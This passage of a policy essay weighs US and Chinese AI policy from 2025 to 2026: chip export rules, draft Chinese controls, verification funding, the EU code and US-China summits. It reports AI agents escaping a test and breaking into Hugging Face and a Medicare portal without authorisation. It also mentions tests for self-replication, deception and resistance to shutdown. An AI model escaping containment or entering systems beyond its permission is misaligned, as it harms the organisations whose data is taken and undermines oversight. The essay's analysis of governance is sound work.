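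The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, turned the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials would stop presuming that they should refuse licences for such chips and would consider each application on its merits. Under the rule, exporters had to certify that enough chips remained available in the United States. BIS also required an independent laboratory to test every shipment before export, and required buyers to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

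A government that ranked relative advantage above everything else would not have allowed these sales at any price. If Nvidia sold China $10 billion worth of H200s, the government's 25 per cent share would be $2.5 billion, about a twentieth of what the Department of War wants for AI infrastructure. Officials would not have accepted so little if they believed the chips might decide who reached superintelligence first.

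Defenders of the sales say they do serve American advantage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in July 2025 that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and that Nvidia would hold back its best products. This argument has some merit, because a Chinese company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to help Huawei improve its own chips, and the administration did keep Nvidia's newest generation off the market. But it supports the kind of advantage David Sacks had in mind, a world that runs on American technology, rather than a lead in building the most capable model. Lutnick also linked the return of the H20 to a deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, which American factories needed, so by his account the administration was prepared to trade some of its lead in computing for those magnets.

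The sales fit the trust view no better. Someone who expected a mutual race to end in catastrophe would not want to give the other side faster chips without getting some restraint in exchange. The administration asked for money and magnets, not for any limit on what Chinese laboratories could train, so the sales do not look like a small concession by a frightened government to test its rival's intentions. The 2025 reversals are therefore some of the best evidence for the other two views, which are that the officials who made these decisions put commercial goals first, or that American policy depended on which officials were making the decisions.

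Within weeks of the July reversal, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying the chip. Chinese laboratories were short of chips, and a government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably have taken as many as it could get. Beijing might have been holding out for better chips or protecting Huawei's sales. Either way, it accepted slower progress for the time being, which supports the evidence from its planning documents that it values self-reliance more than speed.

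### The November 2026 rule

The US government has since tightened one part of the controls. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been renting them from data centres in other countries. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad. But a Chinese laboratory could still rent chips from a data centre that someone else owned.

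A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addressed this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The rule also brings back licensing for many countries where the administration had stopped enforcing it in 2025. It adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries covered, because officials fear buyers there will pass chips on to China. American companies operating in those five countries are mostly exempt.

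The timing of the new rule makes it less certain that the administration had returned to putting advantage first. Officials knew about remote access by January at the latest, because exporters had to list remote users in China under the H200 rule, yet they left the gap open for another ten months. Morrison Foerster notes that lawyers expected Congress to scrutinise the administration's handling of chip exports, so the new rule may have been partly a response to critics at home. Because the rule requires licences instead of imposing a ban, officials can grant or withhold them the next time they bargain with Beijing. The exemption for American companies also helps those companies win business from foreign data centres.

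One detail in the announcement supports the fourth view. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although BIS normally writes export controls. It is unusual for an agency to publish a rule and point out that others wrote it. The press release does not explain why BIS did so, but the attribution suggests that the departments did not all want the same thing, or at least that some did not want credit for the rule.

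### China's draft controls

China is considering its own export controls. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* reports that officials began private talks with companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, in June 2026. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

China's Commerce Ministry published a draft export control list covering 23 AI technologies on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need permission to install restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through websites or apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or research papers is exempt, and future open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export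 and that it aimed partly to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption weakens the claim about misuse. A criminal who wants a Chinese model for hacking will download a freely available one, which the draft exempts. The draft would mainly affect restricted models that a company installs for a paying foreign customer, whose identity the company already knows. In the ministry's defence, no rule can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and licensing would let officials examine later open-source models before their release. If officials blocked a model because it was too good at designing pathogens, even though Chinese companies wanted to release it, the stated aim would become much more convincing.

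Free models have spread Chinese technology around the world, and companies have reportedly warned regulators that tighter export controls would slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The ministry has avoided most of these drawbacks by exempting so much open-source technology, which suggests that it values foreign adoption more than secrecy. Like the American controls, the draft limits who can have a technology and does nothing to slow its development at home, so it provides very little evidence about whether Beijing would accept mutual restraint.

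### Paying for verification

If a government funded ways to verify limits on AI, that would be better evidence of interest in mutual restraint than anything in the budgets above. For example, equipment that lets a foreign inspector confirm how much computing power a training run used, without seeing the model, is useful mainly to a government that might agree to a limit.

The worked example gives an idea of how much such a government should be willing to pay for research on verification. On a scale where leading without a catastrophe is worth 100 points, mutual restraint in the stag hunt is worth 60 and a mutual race −22.4, a difference of 82.4. Research that raised the chance of agreement by one percentage point would therefore be worth about 0.8 points, or about $8 billion to a government that valued such a lead at $1 trillion. The $1 trillion figure is invented, but even a much smaller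 one would justify a research programme many times the size of CAISI.

The published figures show no programme on anything like that scale, though they are too coarse to rule one out. Gates and Szakal do not list verifying international limits among the aims for CAISI's larger budget. In Britain, DSIT plans to give £1.22 billion over four years to ARIA, an agency that funds risky research, but does not break the total down by programme. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began with £59 million, aims to produce mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set bounds. Such guarantees could help enforce a treaty that required them, but they would not show whether a country was secretly training another system. There may be other relevant work in weapons laboratories or intelligence budgets.

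The US government has begun to build part of a system for verifying limits on computing power, though it does not call it that. To check such a limit, inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are, what they can do and who is using them. The January 2026 rule requires much of that information about H200s sold to China, and under the November rule, data centres must know how much computing power they supply to Chinese companies. Exporters and their customers pay for most of this, so little of the cost appears in any budget.

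These checks apply only to the rival, as would be expected from a government that wanted to win. Requiring the same laboratory tests and lists of users for American data centres, and offering to share the results with Beijing, would suggest a different aim. A secret verification programme could not reassure a rival in this way, because no government would rely on inspection equipment that its own engineers could not examine.

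## Why governments act on misuse but rarely on loss of control

Governments have spent little on the tools that would make a shared limit on AI possible, but they have made many rules about it. Most of these rules try to stop people from misusing AI to build weapons, break into computers or make sexual images of someone without consent. Few deal with the possibility of a system escaping its developers' control. The trust view is right only if leaders fear loss of control enough to give up a lead, and leaders who feared it that much would probably also act on it at home.

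The table covers the main measures, except for those that responded to a series of AI break-ins in 2026.

| Place | Measure | Force | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Take It Down Act, 2025 | Binding | Sexual images, including deepfakes | No |
| United States | Pre-release review, June 2026 | Voluntary | Hacking | No |
| United States | CAISI's model tests | Voluntary | Cyber, biological and chemical threats | Not among the tests in the 2025 action plan |
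| California | Frontier AI law, 2025 | Binding | Yes | Yes, through disclosure and incident reports |
| China | Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding | Mainly forbidden content | No |
| China | Generative AI standard, 2025 | Recommended | Mainly forbidden content | No |
| China | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Guidance | Yes | Yes |
| EU | AI Act bans and high-risk rules | Binding | Harmful uses and unsafe products | Only through human oversight of each system |
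| EU | AI Act duties for models with systemic risk | Binding | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Code of practice, 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with those duties | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Sexual deepfake offences, 2025 | Binding | Yes | No |
| Britain | AI Security Institute's model tests | Voluntary | Yes | Yes |

Only two binding measures deal directly with loss of control, a California law and the EU's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades their control, and to report serious incidents to the state. The EU's code of practice explains what the AI Act's duties involve.

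### What the EU code asks of developers

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not specify how. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides one method. Companies can sign the code or find another way to show that they comply with the Act. Most leading American developers signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused.

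The European Commission's press release about the finished code, which ASIS International quotes, lists loss of control among the systemic risks that some models could carry. The code itself requires developers to always assess four risks, according to CSET: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains the procedure. A company first decides how much of each risk is acceptable. It then tests the model and, if the risk is too high, adds safeguards and tests again until the risk is acceptable. For example, a company might decide that no model should be able to copy itself to an outside computer without help. If a new model did this in a test, the company would have to restrict or retrain it. The company describes its general method in the Framework and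 how it applied that method to each model in the Model Report.

The code's weakness is that each company chooses its own acceptable level of risk. A developer that thinks loss of control is very unlikely can set a lenient threshold and pass its own test. The Commission has been able to challenge such a choice since August 2026, so the code's value depends on whether Commission officials will tell a company that its threshold is too high. Even so, the code requires more work on loss of control than anything else in the table.

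### China's framework

China released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 at a national cybersecurity event on 15 September 2025, under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The first version, released a year earlier, had warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. Version 2.0 made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles.

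Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap". In a commentary on the regulator's website (reported in China Daily, 2025), he wrote that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival. Wang does not speak for the leadership, but the regulator was content to publish his view.

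In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also find growing concern about loss of control, as well as concern about the abuse of open-source models and the party's constant attention to online content. They treat the framework as a statement of what technical experts and policy advisers think. Some of its references to loss of control are about misuse, because the framework uses the same phrase for knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons spreading beyond the authorities' control.

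The framework has no penalties, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes the framework's detailed technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, from design to use. Chinese standards bodies could turn these into tests that companies have to pass, as they have already done for content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect that November, lists 31 risks for companies to check, nearly all of them kinds of harmful or forbidden output. A similar standard for loss of control would be much stronger evidence of official concern than the framework.

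### A new name for Britain's institute

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would focus on security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, which runs policing. The renaming came three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and many people took it as a sign that Britain was following Washington away from safety.

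Britain dropped some work on social harms and put more emphasis on crime, but the institute kept studying loss of control. Two months after the change, it published RepliBench, which tests whether an AI agent can obtain money and computing power, copy its own model files and keep the copy running. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Other staff study how to supervise a model that might be working against its operators. But the institute depends on companies for access to their models and has no power to stop a release.

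### What governments did after the break-ins

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly entered computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. As far as is publicly known, their developers could still shut them down, so these cases fall short of full loss of control. But they were the first real incidents of the kind researchers had warned about, and governments had to decide how to treat them.

In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House initially responded by monitoring the matter, as Revell (2026) reported in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. By August, politicians from both parties were criticizing the limited response and Trump's ties to technology companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents go rogue*.

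In September Trump called fears about AI a hoax. According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he also told the United Nations that the US would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. On 24 September he wrote on Truth Social that he wanted to leave it exactly where it was, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice, which prosecutes people and companies for breaking the law.

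His administration did more within weeks. Five days after that post, he signed the industry accord that asks companies to prevent unintended hacking. He then formed a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. On 9 October, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described a more active stance, including a reporting mandate, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government systems. In November, the new force discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

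These steps would help the government find out about break-ins sooner. None is known to restrict how companies train agents or when companies may connect agents to the internet.

Australia went further after an OpenAI agent took information without permission from a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". He ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but kept the findings secret.

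The recommendations are cautious. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and hacking by AI agents. Another suggestion is to create an offence of failing to prevent such an incident. Albanese promised more. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that he announced a regulator with power to fine any frontier company operating in Australia. Its standards would require companies to manage serious risks, keep security controls throughout a model's development, and quickly notify the government when a model acts against its developers' intentions. The new laws are expected to start in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026).

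If Australia passes these laws, it will have binding rules on one form of loss of control less than two years after the breach. It gives up little because it has no frontier developer of its own.

### The pause in code-breaking research

In the strongest American action of 2026 against a dangerous capability, the administration asked AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, which keeps messages and payments private. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress in this area. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

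The request became public in early December but must have been made earlier. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, says Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google since November. The *New York Times* had named only OpenAI and Anthropic, and VandeHei says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA was also considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would have to limit what their customers' models could do, and the NSA would see important findings first.

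On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that did not mention a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun adding safeguards against new attacks on widely used encryption. They also defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace the system. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. OpenAI's Sam Altman was more deferential, telling a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions, but he called encryption "a little bit of special case".

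The episode shows that Washington can slow frontier research within weeks and without a new law. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind. The United States may therefore have given up around two-thirds of its lead in cryptography, with no matching promise from Beijing.

The reported motives for the pause are mixed, so it doesn't clearly show a government putting safety above winning. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, and keeping a discovery from a rival protects an advantage. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it would benefit from seeing every new method first. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The pause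 also covered only one line of research, and the companies kept building more capable models.

There is no public sign of a similar request to pause development of autonomous agents after they broke into outside systems. The public record may be incomplete, because VandeHei reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without saying why. If officials stopped any of them because it deceived its testers or resisted control, the government takes loss of control more seriously than its published rules suggest.

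### The price of acting

There are several possible reasons why governments act on misuse but rarely on loss of control. Only one implies that leaders believe loss of control is a real danger and accept it for the sake of a lead in AI. On that explanation, governments act on misuse because doing so requires little sacrifice, and rarely act on loss of control because preventing it would mean slowing AI development.

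In the worked example, a president could fear misuse and loss of control equally but act only on misuse. A lone lead is worth 100 − 1100*p*, so each percentage point of catastrophic risk lowers its value by 11 points. Suppose the president sees a 1 per cent risk from each danger. A safeguard that halves the misuse risk, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, gains 5.5 points. If adopting it loses 1 point, the president will still do so. Limits that removed the risk of loss of control altogether would gain 11 points, but accepting restraint instead of a lead loses 40, so the president would refuse them.

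The pattern of which governments have acted fits this explanation fairly well. The EU and Australia have written or promised binding rules on loss of control, and the companies those rules would affect most are American. California has leading laboratories, but its law requires disclosure, which barely slows them. Britain funds research on loss of control, which suggests that its officials believe the risk is real, but it has passed no law on frontier models, and such a law might drive investment away.

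But expense and delay do not explain why the United States has left out measures that would add almost none of either. The June 2026 review could have tested models for deception as well as hacking, with the same access and in the same 30 days. A government that saw the danger but refused to slow AI development would still want to know how close the danger was.

### Culprits, agencies and precedents

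Misuse also suits existing government institutions. Police can arrest a culprit, spies can watch one, and agencies already have budgets and legal powers to deal with hacking, smuggling and weapons. In his remark about the Justice Department, Trump assumed that somebody had committed a crime. When an AI agent breaks into a system by itself, it may be hard to find anyone to charge. Months after the Medicare incident, it was still unclear whether any Australian law had been broken.

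Officials tend to fit a new problem into a category they know. *Terms of Reference*, in which the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) set out the review, calls the breach an "AI-driven cyber incident", and cybersecurity bodies played a large part in the review. In Washington, the encryption problem went to the NSA, which according to VandeHei is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models and handle such a crisis. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, blames the Hugging Face incident partly on the structures that oversee AI and partly on poor security at the laboratories.

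Precedents also make it easier for governments to act on misuse. Governments have fought over encryption since the 1990s, when the United States tried to control the export of strong encryption and eventually failed. They also have decades of experience with biological and chemical weapons. But before 2026 they had no real case of an AI agent attacking an outsider on its own, so a minister who proposed a law against it would have had to rely on laboratory tests and thought experiments.

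Weak institutions and missing precedents explain why governments were slow to act and why officials treated the break-ins as a cybersecurity problem. They explain less well why governments did nothing, since governments can build institutions when they want them. Britain set up its institute within months in 2023, and Albanese announced a regulator less than two months after the Medicare breach became public. If weak institutions and missing precedents were the whole cause, inaction would not be evidence of how governments rank catastrophe.

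### Lobbying

Developers have more reason to oppose rules on loss of control than rules on misuse. A ban on making weapons with AI mostly restricts customers, whereas requiring a model to be provably controllable could delay its release. American companies have told Washington for years that regulation would let China take the lead, and France fought the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models after Mistral's adviser campaigned against them. Altman's phrase about a special case fits this pattern, because he accepts the government's authority over one kind of misuse without accepting it elsewhere.

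Industry is divided, though. Amodei has called for a slower pace, and most big developers accepted an EU code that requires them to assess loss of control. Companies also resist misuse rules that hurt them, as they did in the 1990s fight over encryption. Lobbying probably weakens rules on loss of control, but it works best on politicians who had little desire to pass them. Successful lobbying is therefore evidence of weak institutions or mild concern. It does not show that a government would refuse a limit that also applied to its rival.

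### Doubt

Finally, officials may not expect AI to escape control. Trump expressed this view most plainly in his remark about a hoax, though a president who wants to reassure investors might say the same whatever he believed.

People may also doubt that the risk is near. Sheehan describes a 2024 conference in Shanghai where Andrew Yao called for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Wen Gao, who had co-written the 2021 paper on catastrophic AI, described AGI as a distant possibility. An official who agrees with Gao can accept the argument about loss of control and still see no reason for a law this year. That would help explain why China has a framework on the subject but no binding rule.

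Leaders who doubt the risk of losing control of AI may pass the same laws as leaders who knowingly accept it, but the doubters have more reason to change course when they see agents break into government systems. Washington moved from monitoring to a reporting mandate in under three months, which suggests that doubt was part of the reason for its inaction. The lack of a deception test also suggests doubt, because a worried government would have wanted one even if it had no intention of slowing development. American inaction therefore more likely reflects doubt than a deliberate choice to risk catastrophe for a lead in AI. If the White House adds tests for deception and resistance to shutdown but still refuses any limit on development, doubt will no longer be a good explanation.

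## What governments have offered and refused in AI negotiations

A government that would never slow its own AI companies alone might still do so if its rival agreed to the same limits. This willingness can show up in negotiations, where a government can offer to hold back if others do too, but not in domestic laws, which bind only one side.

The table lists the main episodes since 2023. The fourth column shows what a country whose companies lead in AI stood to lose in each, because mutual restraint would require that country to give up some of its lead.

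| Episode | Main commitment or proposal | Who accepted | Cost to a leader in AI | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Study the risks and keep meeting | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None | Nothing specific to check |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | An exchange of views | The US and China, without a joint statement | None | Nothing to check |
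| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | The US and China | None | No |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 signatories, including China but not the US or Britain | None | Nothing specific to check |
| China's proposals, 2023 and 2025 | Risk testing, fewer technology barriers, a world AI body | Mostly developing countries | Looser export controls | Export controls yes, safety promises no |
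| UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | Yearly scientific reports and a forum | All UN members, though the US later voted against the panel's line-up | None | The reports are public |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Wider access to AI | More than 80 signatories, including the US, Britain and China | None | Nothing specific to check |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | A dialogue on AI | The US and China | None | Yes, if the talks are announced |
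| Washington summit, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The US and China | Some secrecy | Barely |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | The US and China, by the American account | Depends on the wording | No |

### Summit declarations

The Bletchley Declaration is the strongest statement about AI danger that the United States and China have both signed. The signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental, and named problems with human control of the models as one source. They promised to study the risks, develop their own policies and meet again, but none of these promises limits how fast a country can build models.

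On the second day of the Bletchley summit, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states should help test new models before release. China did not join them. It attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement, whose signatories planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China may have disliked the thresholds or a process led by US allies.

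The most demanding promise in Seoul came from companies. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company would set for itself.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The declaration dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. It said little about dangerous models, so refusing to sign it was not necessarily a rejection of safety, though many people took it as one. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security well enough, a complaint that a government seeking strict limits on frontier models could also have made. Vance's speech in Paris suggests that Washington had other reasons, but nobody had proposed a limit for it to turn down.

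A year later the United States did sign the declaration of the New Delhi summit, which was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration imposed no rules. The hosts had also changed the summits' name, from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi.

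### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over export controls. In Geneva they raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Diplomats usually use "candid" to indicate that the two sides disagreed.

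A second round never took place as planned, but in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made that commitment in 2022. China had not made it before Lima, so this was a change in its public position.

The promise required neither country to give up any capability. No nuclear power is known to want a machine that can start a nuclear war by itself, and leaders have good reason to keep that decision for themselves. Verifying the promise would mean letting a rival examine the command systems that both countries guard most closely. When China accepted this principle about AI, it was still refusing to hold separate talks on nuclear arms control, which it had suspended four months earlier in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

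### China's proposals and the United Nations

Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. On safety, he proposed that governments test AI systems, grade them by risk and keep them under human control. But he also objected to technological monopolies, to "exclusive groups" and to unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. In practice, those measures were the American chip controls, then a year old.

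Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced a 13-point AI action plan in July 2025, three days after Trump published his own. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. The plan covers safety, data centres, open-source software, technical standards and training for developing countries. It does not limit what developers may build, and Li did not propose letting the new organisation inspect laboratories. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South (Asia Times, 2026).

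Accepting the Chinese proposals in full would have required the United States to give up its chip controls and China to give up very little. Washington's refusal therefore shows that it valued those controls, but not how it would have responded to an offer that also bound China.

At the United Nations, the United States and China have readily agreed on general principles. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI governance, whose first full meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy or cover military AI.

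The Trump administration opposed even that, voting against the list of experts in February 2026. Only Paraguay joined it, and 117 countries voted in favour. The vote is slightly better evidence of how the administration ranks AI risks than the refusal in Paris, because a government that feared loss of control and distrusted its rival would have a use for scientists whose findings both sides might believe. But the administration objected to the UN's authority, and it has also opposed UN bodies that have nothing to do with AI.

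### Beijing, May 2026

Loss of control seemed to be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the two governments were considering three risks: frontier models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave in unplanned ways, and terrorists or criminals who use open-source models for large attacks.

The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and renewed access for American beef, but does not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House wrote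 its fact sheet for workers, farmers and industry, so it may have left out the dialogue only because officials did not expect those readers to care about it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already told CNBC about the talks. Domino Theory quoted him as saying the two countries would work out best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This aim covers misuse but not the first of the three reported risks. It also suits a country that is ahead, because keeping models away from outsiders protects its lead.

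Worry about cyberattacks gave China a more specific reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says Chinese officials at first treated Anthropic's Mythos as hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. They later began to worry that American companies would keep such hacking tools to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems stayed exposed. That gives Beijing an incentive to support rules on cyberattacks and crisis communication. But Lee says Beijing also sees AI agents as a chance to overtake its rivals, so it will probably pursue guardrails and faster deployment at the same time.

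Talks can also help a government that only wants to win. Former American officials interviewed for *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) recommended the dialogue partly because it would help the US government learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

### Washington, September 2026

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that the two countries held their "first dialogue on AI" during trade talks in the United States, shortly before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. However, the two governments had already held AI talks in Geneva. Trade negotiators had taken over the subject because they already met often. This made the talks easier to arrange, but it also meant that AI safety was negotiated alongside tariffs and rare earths, so either side could trade it for something else.

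The summit produced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The American text is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese text. The two are so similar that negotiators must have agreed on most of the wording. They differ on the date of the next exchange, which is "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

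Reports of the private conversation differ more. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, which Stan quotes, Xi told Trump that their countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and that it must stay under human control. According to the same account, Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and called for more cooperation. The White House had not published its own version by the next morning.

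But when Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology where it was, he added, "That is China's position also." If he was right, neither government wanted new limits, and the two were in deadlock. Trump's account of what China wants is poor evidence, but the Chinese account doesn't contradict it. Xi asked for talks, human control and action against misuse, none of which is a limit on what a laboratory may build.

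Trump also said around the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is about as close as he has come to ranking the outcomes in public. He put a lead above new rules, but he did not say what he would do if the same rules also held China back. Kratsios was more categorical about institutions, writing in a post that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). That would presumably rule out a cap that relied on international inspectors.

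The Trump-Xi summit came at an unusually good time for a bigger offer. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) recounts that Amodei had just announced a slowdown at Anthropic and Sam Altman had scaled back development at OpenAI. Amodei had also acknowledged that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Xi could have offered to have Chinese laboratories slow down too, and Trump could have asked him to, but neither is known to have done so. Beijing had some reason to doubt a slowdown that two foreign companies had announced and nobody could verify, but a conditional offer would have protected against that risk.

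### What an incident channel is worth

Both governments could accept the incident channel without changing how they rank anything else. In the prisoner's dilemma row of the worked example, each side gets 8.8 from a mutual race when the risk of catastrophe is 3 per cent. Suppose the channel cuts that risk by 0.1 percentage points by stopping one government from mistaking the other's runaway system for an attack. Each side then gets about 9.8 from the race without giving up any lead it has.

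Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sending such a warning would be harder than agreeing to set up a channel for it, because the government would be admitting a failure and perhaps revealing what its best model could do. OpenAI was slow to tell even Australia, a friendly country, about the Medicare breach. If Washington or Beijing promptly reported an embarrassing incident that the other had not noticed, that would be far better evidence of shared concern than the agreement to set up the channel.

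Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents the agreement would cover or what each side would tell the other. Without a definition, it is hard to show that a government that says nothing has broken the agreement.

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The superpowers had already been negotiating over a nuclear test ban for years when they agreed on the hotline in June 1963, and they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. Supporters of arms control can find the comparison encouraging, but no similar negotiation over AI capability is known to exist.

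### Shenzhen, November 2026

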